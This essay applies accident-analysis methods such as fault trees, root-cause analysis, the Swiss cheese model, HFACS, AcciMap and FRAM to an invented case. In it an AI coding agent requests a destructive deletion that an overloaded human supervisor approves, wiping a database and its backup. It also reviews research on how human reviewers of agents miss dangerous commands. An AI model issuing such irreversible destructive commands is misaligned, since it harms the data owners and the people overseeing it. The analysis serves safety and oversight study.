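The tree has two minimal cut sets, {D, R, C, N} and {D, R, C, U}. Training the supervisor to read every command would remove only the first, because she could still read a command and fail to understand it. Moving the backup or narrowing the credential would remove both. This is an argument against relying on retraining, even if the supervisor was careless.

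Analysts can also use probabilities to compare fixes. Suppose there are 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 would erase the database, which works out to about one every 50 working days. Suppose also that the supervisor refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. With the credential and backup as they are, the company would lose its data about once every 58 working days. Training that doubled her refusal rate would extend this to about 69 days. Moving the backup would prevent permanent loss by this route.

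The staffing cut is harder to place. If the company restored the second reviewer and required both to approve, and the second was as likely to refuse as the first, the same arithmetic would give 67 days between losses, assuming the two make mistakes independently. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) gives an example of why they might not. A radiotherapy clinic can have a second physicist check each treatment plan, but if the clinic is too busy, both may miss the same error. If the second reviewer instead took half of the queue, each would have nearly five minutes per request, which might make N less likely without ruling it out. The inputs to a gate are events that either happened or did not, so a gate is a poor way to represent a decision that made a mistake more likely.

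### What hospital teams recommend

The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American health-care organisations and programmes, has required RCA for serious incidents since 1995, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on adult community mental health services, found that more than 80% of the literature treated RCA as the dominant approach. Much of that literature criticised RCA, mainly for oversimplifying causes, and objected that its name implies a single cause leading in a straight line to the harm. Some researchers considered it a poor fit for rare and complex events such as suicide, for which investigators seldom find a root cause.

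Wong and Pawlicki describe a related habit, "root cause seduction", in which a team looks for one cause or very few. They also cite a review of several years of hospital RCAs, in which it was not unusual for the analysis to stop at human error. The remedies follow a similar pattern. According to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, Kellogg and colleagues found that RCA teams most often proposed training and policy reinforcement, and rarely redesigned a process.

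This evidence shows what teams recommend but does not establish that the method led them to recommend it. A team might understand that a screen is badly designed and still propose training, because it can arrange training itself but would have to persuade somebody else to pay for a new screen. Researchers have also done little rigorous work on whether RCA reduces harm.

Defenders of RCA can reply that these faults come from how it is carried out, and that better rules would correct them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has refined its procedure several times, most recently in 2021. Before interviewing anyone, its teams draw an initial flow diagram, list what they do not know, and work through "triage questions". Two of its rules apply directly to the supervisor. Every human error must have a preceding cause, and violating a procedure cannot be a root cause. The first analyst's chain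 of whys would be unfinished under these rules.

Wong and Pawlicki illustrate the procedure with a published case, to which they added plausible details. A patient with rectal cancer received radiation 10 cm from the intended spot. The patient had refused the small tattoo that normally marks the position, so staff used a temporary mark under a dressing. They measured from the tip of the tailbone, but the treatment chart referred to the mark, and a rushed check missed the discrepancy. Asking "why" only a few times could have ended with the therapist who lined up the machine or the colleague who checked the chart. The triage questions instead covered whether the system could tolerate a fault and whether managers had communicated adequately with staff. The answers pointed to the department's unclear rules on which marks were acceptable and how to record them. Because the example is partly invented,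 it shows only that an RCA can reach management when its questions cover management.

The best-known attempt to improve the remedies that come out of root-cause analysis is RCA2 ("root cause analyses and actions"), a 2015 guideline from the US National Patient Safety Foundation. RCA2 sorts remedies into three tiers by how likely they are to prevent a repeat, and recommends choosing at least one from the top two. The top tier includes physical changes and "forcing functions", which make the wrong action impossible. The middle tier includes lighter workloads and better software, and the bottom tier includes training, warnings, new policies and double checks.

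In the invented incident, a credential that could not delete the database would belong in the top tier, and a reminder to read commands in the bottom one. The second analyst's remedy, another reviewer, would belong in the middle tier if that person shared the queue and so lightened the workload, but in the bottom tier if they only double-checked the first reviewer's work. Tracing the loss to a management decision therefore doesn't guarantee a strong remedy. RCA2 is probably most useful to a team that has stopped its analysis too early, because the team has to find something better than retraining even if it blames the supervisor.

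Both sets of rules come from hospitals and were written with human error in mind. A rule that every human error needs a preceding cause would not cover an AI's error, so a team could still end its analysis at "the AI model proposed a destructive command".

### The search for one decisive step

Some AI researchers are deliberately looking for endings of that kind. Automated failure attribution uses a language model as a judge, which reads the log of a failed task and picks out the agent and the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the problem for teams of language-model agents that divide up a task. They call a mistake "decisive" if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If Z(τ) is 1 when a run τ fails and 0 when it succeeds, a mistake by agent i at step t is decisive when:

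Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

Here τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. Earlier steps stay the same, and later steps adjust to the correction. This applies the but-for test to one step at a time. When a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest is the official answer.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In 2025, the best automated method for identifying the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at finding the exact step, with 14.2% accuracy. Results have since improved. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked newer models for the step, and the best scores were 52% on short logs and 39% on longer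 ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had the judge model first map which steps relied on which earlier ones. The judge then found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When cases and the exact step in 52.7%.

Long logs remain difficult to analyze. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested their method on runs averaging 156 steps, and it found the exact step at most 23.6% of the time.

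Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer dataset whose creators inserted an error at a known step. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on 300 of its text cases, and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 91.4% after training on other cases from the same dataset. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that some of the inserted errors can be located without judging what went wrong. In one agent system, the written reasoning stopped right after the error in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was almost always correct. Judges trained on those runs scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

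There may also be no single right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that had contributed to a failure. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

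Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a judge who only reads a log cannot distinguish a cause from something that accompanied the failure. They propose restoring the software to its state at the suspected step, changing what the agent sees and letting it continue. Hospital investigators have no equivalent. The replay has to be accurate, however. In a test without any language model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Depending on the failure rate, 9 or 20 of the replays diverged from the original run because the saved state left out the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. When they saved that too, all 24 matched.

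### Can a decisive step be a flaw in the oversight arrangement?

Zhang and colleagues define the task so that the answer must be an agent and a step, which rules out the broad credential. Jin and colleagues explicitly allow only the model's actions as candidates, which also rules out the supervisor's click. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes runs that failed purely because of a technical timeout from labelling, since the cause was obvious and lay outside the agent. These choices are sensible for a tool that helps developers debug agents, but they would be poor ones for investigating an accident, because they assume from the start that the agent was at fault.

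Adding the supervisor to the list of agents would not help much. Suppose the agent asks to delete the data at step 40 and the supervisor approves the request at step 41. Correcting either step would have saved the data, so both are decisive, but the official answer is step 40 because the rule selects the earliest decisive step. An approval always follows the request, so the supervisor escapes blame whenever the request was itself a decisive mistake, and no one has to examine what she could see or how much time she had.

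An analyst could add the credential and the backup as "step 0", since both were in place before the run began. The analysis would then name one of them as the cause whenever correcting it would have saved the data, again only because it came first. For failures that no single correction would have prevented, *DCFA* (2026) instead picks the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This handles joint causes better, but it still selects only one step from the log.

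The omission matters because the log doesn't record much of what determines a supervisor's position. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 incidents, concludes that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation has set up the agent as well as on the model. Some researchers have begun to widen the range of causes a reviewer can assign. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes nine labels for failures, including "authority" and "governance" as well as "agent", and lets a reviewer record a primary cause and several contributing ones.

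*DAAF* (2026) goes further and tries to identify which lasting part of a system developers should change. It was trained on the results of controlled replacements, and its repairs fixed 63% of failed runs on a set of telecom support tasks. In combination with others, 31% of replacements made a difference, compared with 11% of those made alone, so testing one correction at a time can miss many useful ones. The method chooses only from parts that someone has registered beforehand. A company could register the credential and the location of the backup, then replay the lost-database incident with each one changed. It could also register the approval prompt, but testing a clearer prompt would require a person to read it while handling 200 requests a day.

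## Does the Swiss cheese model treat the supervisor as a defence or as a hole?

The broad credential and the badly placed backup were weaknesses long before the agent asked to delete anything. James Reason, a British psychologist, developed the Swiss cheese model partly to make investigators look for such weaknesses. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model to an evening in 1987, when Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched a first version on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. The planes came from "defence in depth", the nuclear industry's practice of placing several safeguards one behind another. Reason published versions of the drawing in books in 1990 and 1997, but the best-known version, with slices of cheese, comes from a short article he wrote for doctors.

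Reason (2000) describes three sorts of defensive layer in *Human error*. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some depend on people, such as pilots and control room operators, and others depend on procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, which Reason compares to holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no harm because the next layer stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many layers briefly line up.

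Reason gives two explanations for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually immediate and short-lived. At Chernobyl, for example, operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and can lie dormant for years. Some make errors more likely, as the company's staffing cut probably did, while others leave a lasting gap in the defences, as the shared disk did. Reason first called them latent errors, but changed the name on Wreathall's advice because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

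The supervisor fits this scheme both as a defence and as a hole. She is a defence, like a control room operator, because the company put her there to stop dangerous commands. But approving the deletion was an unsafe act by somebody in direct contact with the system, which makes it an active failure and therefore a hole. The two descriptions are compatible because the hole is in the slice she forms, but they lead to different inquiries. An investigator who treats her as a defence will ask how many bad commands one person reading 200 a day could be expected to catch, while one who treats her approval as an unsafe act will ask what she did wrong.

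The agent is harder to place. Its design can count as a latent condition, because Reason lists designers' decisions as a source of such conditions. The command it proposed that day had the immediate effect of an active failure, but no person committed it. An investigator could instead treat the agent as the hazard that the layers were there to stop. This is reasonable, but it puts the agent outside the layers, like bad weather, and gives nobody a reason to ask why it proposed the command.

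### The supervisor as a defence

If the supervisor is a layer, the company can estimate how much protection she adds. Suppose the agent proposes 50 dangerous commands a year, she misses 10% of them, and the backup fails 2% of the time. If the two failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely, the company can multiply the figures:

Losses per year = 50 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.1

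Together, the two fairly ordinary layers would allow one loss every ten years. The supervisor alone would allow five a year, and the backup alone would allow one a year.

The 2% covers backups that fail for reasons of their own, such as a corrupted file. A backup on the same disk as the database can also fail for the same reason as the database. If a dangerous command wipes the disk, both disappear, and the chance that the backup fails when the company needs it is 100%:

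Losses per year = 50 × 0.10 × 1 = 5

The company now loses its data fifty times as often, although it still seems to have two layers. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because the supervisor would still miss 10% of dangerous commands and the backup would still work on 98% of ordinary days.

A 10% miss rate is also optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of the testers failed to refuse the dangerous command. At that rate, the company would lose its data about 43 times a year with the shared disk and 0.9 times a year with a separate one.

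Layers can also interfere with each other. *Why major accidents are not due to random failures* (Elliott, 2016) gives the example of two aircraft that collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 despite two supposedly independent barriers, air traffic control and the on-board collision-avoidance systems. The controller told one crew to descend while their on-board system told them to climb. They followed the controller, but the other aircraft was also descending, on its own system's instructions.

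A supervisor who relies on the agent's account of what it is doing is not an independent layer either. Suppose the company adds the agent's plain-English explanation of each command to the approval prompt. If the agent has misunderstood a command, its explanation will probably contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose it wrongly describes 40 of the 50 dangerous commands as harmless and describes the other 10 correctly. A supervisor who approves 95% of the first group and 5% of the second lets through 38.5 commands on average, or 77%. A test that used only accurate explanations would have measured a miss rate of 5%.

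A second reviewer reading the same explanations would hardly help. If both reviewers had to approve each command and were equally easy to mislead, about 36 dangerous commands would still get through. A server-generated list of the files a command would delete might help more, because it would not depend on the agent's understanding.

These figures are invented, and they assume a supervisor who reads every explanation. Long experience with a reliable agent could make her less careful. Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006), in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, note that highly reliable automation can make pilots so overconfident and complacent that they follow its instructions even against common sense.

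Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STAMP, objects that Reason's model assumes independent barriers. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that real barriers often depend on one another, sometimes so completely that if one fails they all do, but that this is not a flaw in the model. Hopkins is right about the theory. Reason's latent conditions even give a reason to expect dependence, since a single management decision can weaken several layers at once. But the drawing shows separate, unconnected slices, so an investigator has to think of the connections without its help.

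### The supervisor as an unsafe act

Reason's article has no checklist of holes. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, complained that the theory never defined what the holes were in everyday operations. Their answer was HFACS, a list of failure categories that they first drew up from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. The later version has 19 categories at four levels:

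| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Decision errors; skill-based errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource management (teamwork and communication); personal readiness; physical environment; technological environment |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct known problems; supervisory violations |
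| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; operational process |

The term "unsafe supervision" is misleading in an investigation of an AI agent. It refers to middle managers who supervise staff, for example by training them or planning their shifts, not to people who supervise machines. The woman who approved the command therefore belongs at the first level, with the pilots.

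Coding a case means assigning each of its causes to a category. Shappell and colleagues did this for 1,020 American commercial aviation accidents from 1990 to 2002. They gave six pilots about 16 hours of training, and at least two of them coded each accident separately before settling any disagreements. Specialists in human factors then checked the results. An analyst who coded the lost database in the same way might produce something like this:

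| Fact | Likely category | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approved the command | Skill-based error if she did not read it; decision error if she misjudged it | Routine violation, if she broke a rule that managers let people ignore |
| The prompt showed only the command's text | Technological environment | Resource management, which includes equipment design |
| The agent requested the deletion | Technological environment | None |
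| She had 200 requests a day | Operational process | Planned inappropriate operations |
| The company cut the reviewers from two to one | Resource management | Planned inappropriate operations |
| Nobody acted on two near misses | Failure to correct known problems | Operational process, if no manager saw the reports |
| The credential allowed deletion anywhere | Operational process, at a stretch | Technological environment |
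| The backup was on the same disk | Resource management, at a stretch | Operational process |

The first row matters because coding the supervisor's click as a routine violation obliges the analyst to look beyond her, while coding it as a skill-based error does not. Skill-based errors are slips in actions that people perform with little conscious thought, such as scanning instruments, and approving the day's 150th prompt could easily become such an action. A routine violation is a habitual breach of the rules that managers tolerate. It sounds worse for the supervisor, but Shappell and Wiegmann say that anyone who finds one must look further up the chain for the people who failed to enforce the rule.

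The agent and the prompt fall into the same category as the old design fault that led pilots to confuse the flap lever with the landing gear lever. The 2000 version of HFACS had no category for technology, and the later version still doesn't let an analyst record that the agent itself made a poor decision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a category for an agent's "cognitive errors" to fill this gap.

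The last two rows are awkward for a different reason: none of the 19 HFACS categories is for a missing safeguard. Wreathall's original scheme had five elements: senior decision-makers, line managers, preconditions, productive activities and defences. The four levels of HFACS correspond roughly to the first four and leave out defences, although Shappell and Wiegmann's version of the cheese diagram still mentions "failed or absent defenses". An analyst can therefore describe the shared disk only as a symptom of bad management. HFACS also has no place for the supervisor as a defence, so it records only her failure, whereas Reason's model shows her as a slice with a hole in it.

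In the aviation study, at least one skill-based error appeared in 56.5% of the accidents, compared with 1.5% for the technological environment and 4.9% for operational process, the most common organisational category. The coders recorded no failures to correct a known problem. That is hard to believe of 1,020 accidents, but they were told to classify only the causes that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, had already named. The researchers had also selected accidents that involved an error by aircrew or their managers. The figures probably reflect where the original investigators stopped as much as why the aircraft crashed, and Shappell and colleagues warn that organisational influences often go unnoticed or unreported.

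HFACS may be more useful during an investigation, when a blank category can prompt someone to ask a question. Shappell and Wiegmann cite the airliner that crashed into the Potomac River in Washington in 1982, after the captain had repeatedly dismissed the first officer's concerns about the engine instruments. They suggest that whoever paired the two might have been equally responsible, which the official report had not specifically addressed.

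### Dominoes, loops and distant causes

Many of Reason's critics say the model is too linear. Erik Hollnagel calls it "complex linear" because it combines unsafe acts with latent conditions but still adds them up in one direction. Leveson goes further and describes it as a new version of the 1930s domino model, in which each event triggers the next. Wong and Pawlicki also classify both models as "chain-of-event" models.

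Hopkins answers the comparison with dominoes by pointing out that a falling domino is sufficient to bring down the next one, whereas a failed barrier normally leaves the next one standing. Each barrier failure is necessary for the accident, which makes it a but-for cause, but none is sufficient alone. The failures in the fault tree for the lost database combine in the same way.

The answer doesn't address Hollnagel's complaint, however. Suppose managers cut the second reviewer because a year without an accident had made the job look easy. The remaining supervisor has to approve commands faster. Most commands are harmless, so nothing goes wrong, and one reviewer seems to be enough. An investigator could list the staffing cut and the hurried approvals as two holes, but an arrow drawn through them would not show that each had encouraged the other.

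Larouzee and Le Coze still consider the model systemic, because it draws attention to senior decision-makers as well as front-line staff. In 2014, Underwood and Waterson also judged it a viable basis for accident analysis, after comparing three methods on the train derailment at Grayrigg in England. However, a model can direct investigators to senior managers and still explain poorly how the managers' decisions and the supervisor's work affected each other over time.

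Leveson also objects that Reason's model makes an operator's unsafe act the final event. Larouzee and Le Coze call this a misreading, since the final event is the accident. By 1993 Reason had added a path directly from management decisions to the defences, after studying accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which the crew made no error. The shared disk fits this path, because it would have been just as dangerous if it had broken without anyone clicking "approve". Leveson's objection applies better to HFACS, whose first level is unsafe acts and whose second is the preconditions for them.

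Some evidence supports the complaint about vagueness. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a survey in which health professionals who were comfortable using the Swiss cheese drawing saw it without any text. Most correctly took a slice to be a protective barrier, but only about half read the arrow as the path to an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Most thought fixing a hole would improve safety, while few chose adding another barrier. People who agree that an accident was "a Swiss cheese situation" may therefore mean different things. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model, and said it was never meant to be scientific in that sense.

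Reason himself worried in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place. Young and colleagues (2004) warned that investigations could become a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when ordinary human error was the main factor. Every organisation, even one that has never had an accident, has latent conditions, so finding some after a loss does not prove that they contributed to it.

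In 2008 Reason still considered the model systemic, though he thought practical usefulness mattered more than finding a single right view of accidents. Most people in this debate have a stake in it. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that Reason sold consulting services to industry and that his critics may have had similar commercial motives. Hopkins was writing for a volume in Reason's honour.

### What an investigator would learn about the supervisor's job

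Reason's model gives investigators good grounds to ask whether the supervisor could see the danger and had time to act, since his examples of latent conditions include poor equipment and time pressure. HFACS is more specific, but its labels can be misleading. An analyst who finds that the supervisor lacked information or time can record both under "physical or mental limitations", which HFACS lists as a condition of the operator. A prompt that shows too little and a queue that moves too fast can then look like the supervisor's shortcomings. An analyst who notices this problem can avoid it by coding the prompt as technology and the queue as operational process.

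Neither helps much to establish whether she had the power to prevent the loss. Calling her a layer implies that she could stop the hazard, but does not show that the credential and the backup were outside her control. The nearest HFACS category is organisational climate, which includes how a company delegates authority, but an analyst would probably use it only after somebody had asked whether she had that power.

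Both frameworks are most useful for identifying who set the conditions for an accident. An investigator using either would have a reason to trace the staffing cut to management, and the category "failure to correct known problems" should prompt them to find out who had read the two near-miss reports. But HFACS goes no higher than the organisation's own senior management. If the company had bought the agent from an outside firm, an analyst could code the approval prompt as part of the technological environment, but would have no category for that firm's design decisions or for what it knew about how often people approve commands without reading them.

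## What do AcciMap and FRAM reveal about managers, regulators and everyday drift?

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) proposed a framework that includes the suppliers and regulators HFACS leaves out. He described safety as a control problem shared among six levels: government, regulators and associations, company, management, staff and work.

Decisions travel down through these levels. A government passes laws, regulators turn the laws into detailed rules, companies turn the rules into policies, managers turn the policies into plans, and staff act on the plans. Information travels up through work logs, incident reports, safety reviews and eventually public opinion. People at each level need accurate reports from below to correct problems. In the invented incident, the near-miss reports either stopped partway up or reached somebody who did nothing.

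The levels also change at different speeds. Rasmussen pointed out that technology changes faster than management, and legislation is slower still. A company could replace its coding agent several times before a legislature passed one law about such agents.

### How practice drifts

Workers almost never follow written procedures exactly, and Rasmussen noted that civil servants can strike by following the rules to the letter. Whoever writes a procedure cannot foresee every local condition, so workers have to decide how to handle the rest. They tend to settle on methods that take less effort, while their managers press for methods that cost less.

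Rasmussen pictured working practice as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and the limit of safe operation. Cost pressure pushes practice away from bankruptcy, and the wish to save effort pushes it away from overload. Both push it towards the safety limit, a movement safety researchers call drift. People often cannot see that limit until they have crossed it.

Having several defences can hide drift, because breaching one has no visible effect while another holds. Suppose the supervisor had approved a bad deletion a year earlier, when the backup was on a separate disk. Staff would have restored the files and probably carried on approving commands as before. Rasmussen therefore expected defences to decay steadily under cost pressure, which would make the holes in Reason's slices grow.

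One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for ship design, harbours, cargo, passengers, timetables and the crew's work had each tried to save money or time in their own area. None of them could easily see how their decisions affected precautions that depended on somebody else. Rasmussen concluded that preventing the final act in such a case would probably only delay the accident until another act set it off.

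That conclusion is plausible for the lost database, since the agent would sooner or later have proposed another destructive command. It is less well supported as a general law, because Rasmussen drew on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and such reports leave out organisations that faced the same pressures but corrected themselves.

He also doubted some common remedies. A safety campaign counters drift only while it lasts, and people tend to use up any extra safety margin by working faster or closer to the limit. He preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise near it. The company could do this by adding harmless test commands to the queue and telling the supervisor and her managers how many she caught.

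### Drawing an AcciMap

An AcciMap is a diagram that places the factors behind an accident on Rasmussen's levels and joins them with arrows. His 1997 paper shows one for a truck that slid into a ditch and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The lowest level includes the boulder the truck hit and the snow on the road. Higher up are the driver's choice of route, the haulage company's schedules, the road maintenance budget and national transport policy.

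Rasmussen gave few instructions for making an AcciMap. Wong and Pawlicki's more recent guidance has ten steps. The analyst first chooses the scope, collects evidence and adapts the levels to the case, then makes an ActorMap, which lists the people and organisations responsible for safety at each level. Next, the analyst charts the events, identifies the contributory factors, places each one at the level of the actor it belongs to and draws arrows from causes to effects. The last two steps are to review the finished diagram and have subject experts check it.

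Suppose that no law or industry standard limited what an AI agent could do on a company's servers. An AcciMap of the lost database might then contain these factors:

| Level | Contributory factors |
|---|---|
| Government | No law limits the permissions a company can give an AI agent |
| Regulators and associations | No industry standard covers agents' credentials or approval prompts |
| Company management | Managers cut the reviewers from two to one |
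| Technical and operational management | Staff issued a credential that allowed deletion anywhere, put the backup on the database's disk and did not act on two near misses |
| Processes and actors' activities | The agent requested the deletion; the supervisor approved it |
| Equipment and surroundings | The database and backup shared a disk; the prompt showed only the command's text |

The analyst would draw arrows from the staffing cut and the prompt to the supervisor's approval. The request, the approval and the credential would then link to the deletion, and the deletion and the shared disk to the permanent loss. If the company had bought the agent from an outside firm, the analyst could add that firm to the ActorMap and link its design decisions to the prompt. Rasmussen similarly mapped shipyards and insurers, as well as shipowners, for shipping accidents.

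The supervisor belongs among the actors, one level above the equipment. The agent could go at either level. An ActorMap is meant for people and organisations with responsibility for safety, which an AI agent cannot have, although Wong and Pawlicki's example also includes equipment. Treating the agent as an actor gives the analyst a reason to find out what instructions and information it had when it chose the command, whereas an analyst who treats it as equipment may record its request as a technical fact and look no further.

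Wienen, Bukhsh and colleagues (2026), in *TRAM*, had a related problem when they used AcciMap to study a telecommunications company's service outage. AcciMap's standard levels had no explicit place for software and data, so the researchers added a layer for information technology. The agent, its credential and the approval prompt would all fit in that layer, but an analyst would still have to decide whether to treat the agent's choice as a decision or a malfunction.

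Their version of the method also starts with the technical events that an analyst can describe without mentioning human action. They introduced this step because participants repeatedly needed reassurance that the purpose was not to assign blame, and they report a more constructive atmosphere afterwards. In the invented case, the group would begin with a command that erased a disk holding both copies of the data, then discuss the credential and the backup before anybody mentioned the click.

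### Too many causes and too few reasons

The boxes at the top of the AcciMap are the least certain. A law on agents' permissions would have saved the database only if it had covered this credential and the company had obeyed it. The analyst could also have listed the lack of a law on backups, or on how many approvals one person may handle in a day. An analyst could list endless missing rules, and the method does not determine which ones count as causes.

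A missing rule might be the wrong entry. Rasmussen noted that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules, and that a general duty on employers to remove recognised hazards helped to fill the gap. If a comparable duty to protect customer data already applied to the company, the analyst should ask how regulators enforced that duty and whether managers knew what it required.

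Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, recommends AcciMap for investigating road crashes after comparing eight methods on one fatal accident, but notes that its results depend on the analyst's judgement because it has no built-in categories, and that findings from many accidents are difficult to combine. AcciMap also shows decisions better than the influences behind them. For example, Wong and Pawlicki's short AcciMap of the misplaced radiation treatment attributes a confusing data sheet partly to inadequate attention to human factors when the department introduced it, but does not explain why it got so little attention. An entry like that can shift the criticism that someone should have acted differently from the therapist to the manager without explaining the behaviour of either.

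Expert review partly protects against one analyst's preferences. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* describes how researchers mapped a collision at a railway crossing in Bangladesh. One of them drafted the diagram, the others discussed any disagreements, and the head of the official investigation checked the result. That should catch factual mistakes, but it is less likely to reveal causes that the official investigation missed, because the researchers had relied on its report.

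Salmon and Hulme, in *The big picture on accident causation*, recommend a classification scheme based on their review of AcciMap studies. They also found that factors once associated only with front-line operators occur at many levels. In the case of the lost database, for example, a manager who agreed to the staffing cut without reading the near-miss reports would have made much the same mistake as the supervisor. A standard list of categories would make that resemblance easier to notice, but analysts might ignore factors that aren't on the list, such as missing safeguards, which HFACS leaves out.

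Another objection is that an AcciMap can spread causes so widely that nobody knows what to fix. Wienen and colleagues' analysis of the service outage, which followed a cyberattack, produced 136 recommendations, and their analysis of a mobile roaming failure produced 63, partly because their procedure has experts consider how to prevent, control and compensate for every factor. They later added a way to rank recommendations using five stages of organisational maturity, from improvised work to documented procedures that staff regularly review. This should help a company order the work, but the recommendation that suits its current stage is not necessarily the one that would prevent the most harm.

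Defenders can reply that a long list accurately describes an accident with many causes. Stanton argues that reducing collisions requires changes at every level. But remedies are more practical at some levels than at others. The company could move its backup to another disk within days, whereas it could do little about a missing law except ask for one.

AcciMap also does not show practice moving from safe to unsafe, because, as Stanton points out, the diagram is static. Rasmussen's theory would seem to need that feature. Its arrows normally run in one direction, which makes it hard to draw loops such as the one in which a staffing cut and hurried approvals reinforce each other. Wienen and colleagues allow arrows to form a loop and mark the point where somebody could break it. An analyst might put that mark on the two near-miss reports, because they were evidence that the lack of accidents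 had been partly luck.

### FRAM and normal variation

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals more directly with gradual change. Hollnagel first published it in 2004 as the "Functional Resonance Accident Model". *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a review that Hollnagel co-wrote, reports that early users decided it was a method for studying work in general, so they changed the name but kept the initials.

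Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, starts from the idea that success and failure happen in much the same way. People constantly adjust their work to the time, tools and information they have, and these approximate adjustments are usually good enough. *Where the rubber meets the road*, an article on clinical guidelines, notes that people call the same sort of adjustment "correct" or an "error" depending on how it turned out. A FRAM analyst therefore first describes how the work normally succeeds, then looks at what differed on the day of the accident.

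The description consists of functions, which are activities such as "to approve a command". Each can have up to six aspects:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example for "to approve a command" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The agent's request |
| Output | The result | An approval or a refusal |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The agent has paused |
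| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | Information about the command's effects |
| Control | What guides or regulates it | The review policy and managers' expectations about speed |
| Time | When it must happen, or how long it can take | The minutes available before the next request |

Two functions are linked when the output of one becomes an input or other aspect of the next. The supervisor's approval, for example, is the input that starts the function "to run a command". The analyst then considers how each output might vary in timing (early, on time, late or never) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). The recipient can use an acceptable output with some adjustment, but needs extra time to interpret an imprecise one.

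Next, the analyst looks for places where variations could reinforce each other. Hollnagel calls this "resonance", a term from physics, where small, well-timed pushes can produce a very large swing. Finally, the analyst recommends ways to monitor the variation and to reduce it where it is harmful or encourage it where it is useful.

The time available for each approval could shrink like this over seven months, assuming eight-hour days:

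| Month | What changes | Requests a day | Reviewers | Time for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The agent starts work | 80 | 2 | 12 min |
| March | Developers give it more tasks | 120 | 2 | 8 min |
| April | Managers move one reviewer to another team | 120 | 1 | 4 min |
| May | The agent takes over routine maintenance | 160 | 1 | 3 min |
| June | The company adds more servers | 200 | 1 | 2 min 24 s |
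| July | The supervisor spends half of each day on other work | 200 | 1 | 1 min 12 s |

The time per request falls by 90%, although no single change more than halves it. Suppose a thorough check takes three minutes. By July, the supervisor would need ten hours to check all 200 commands thoroughly, but she has only four. She sensibly gives three minutes to each of the 20 commands that look unusual, which leaves one minute for each of the other 180. On nearly every day this works, and the servers keep running.

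Developers who are tired of waiting for approvals also adjust, by asking the agent to combine several steps into one command. Each request then takes longer to understand, just as the supervisor has less time to read it. She spends one minute on a long command that contains a deletion but otherwise looks routine, and approves it. Nobody has obviously failed at their job, and it would be difficult to say in which month the arrangement became unsafe.

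The backup is harder to explain as normal variation. Somebody may have moved it to the database's disk to save money, and an analyst could call that one more adjustment. But a competent engineer could have recognised the danger beforehand, so treating every weakness as normal variation risks excusing a plain design fault.

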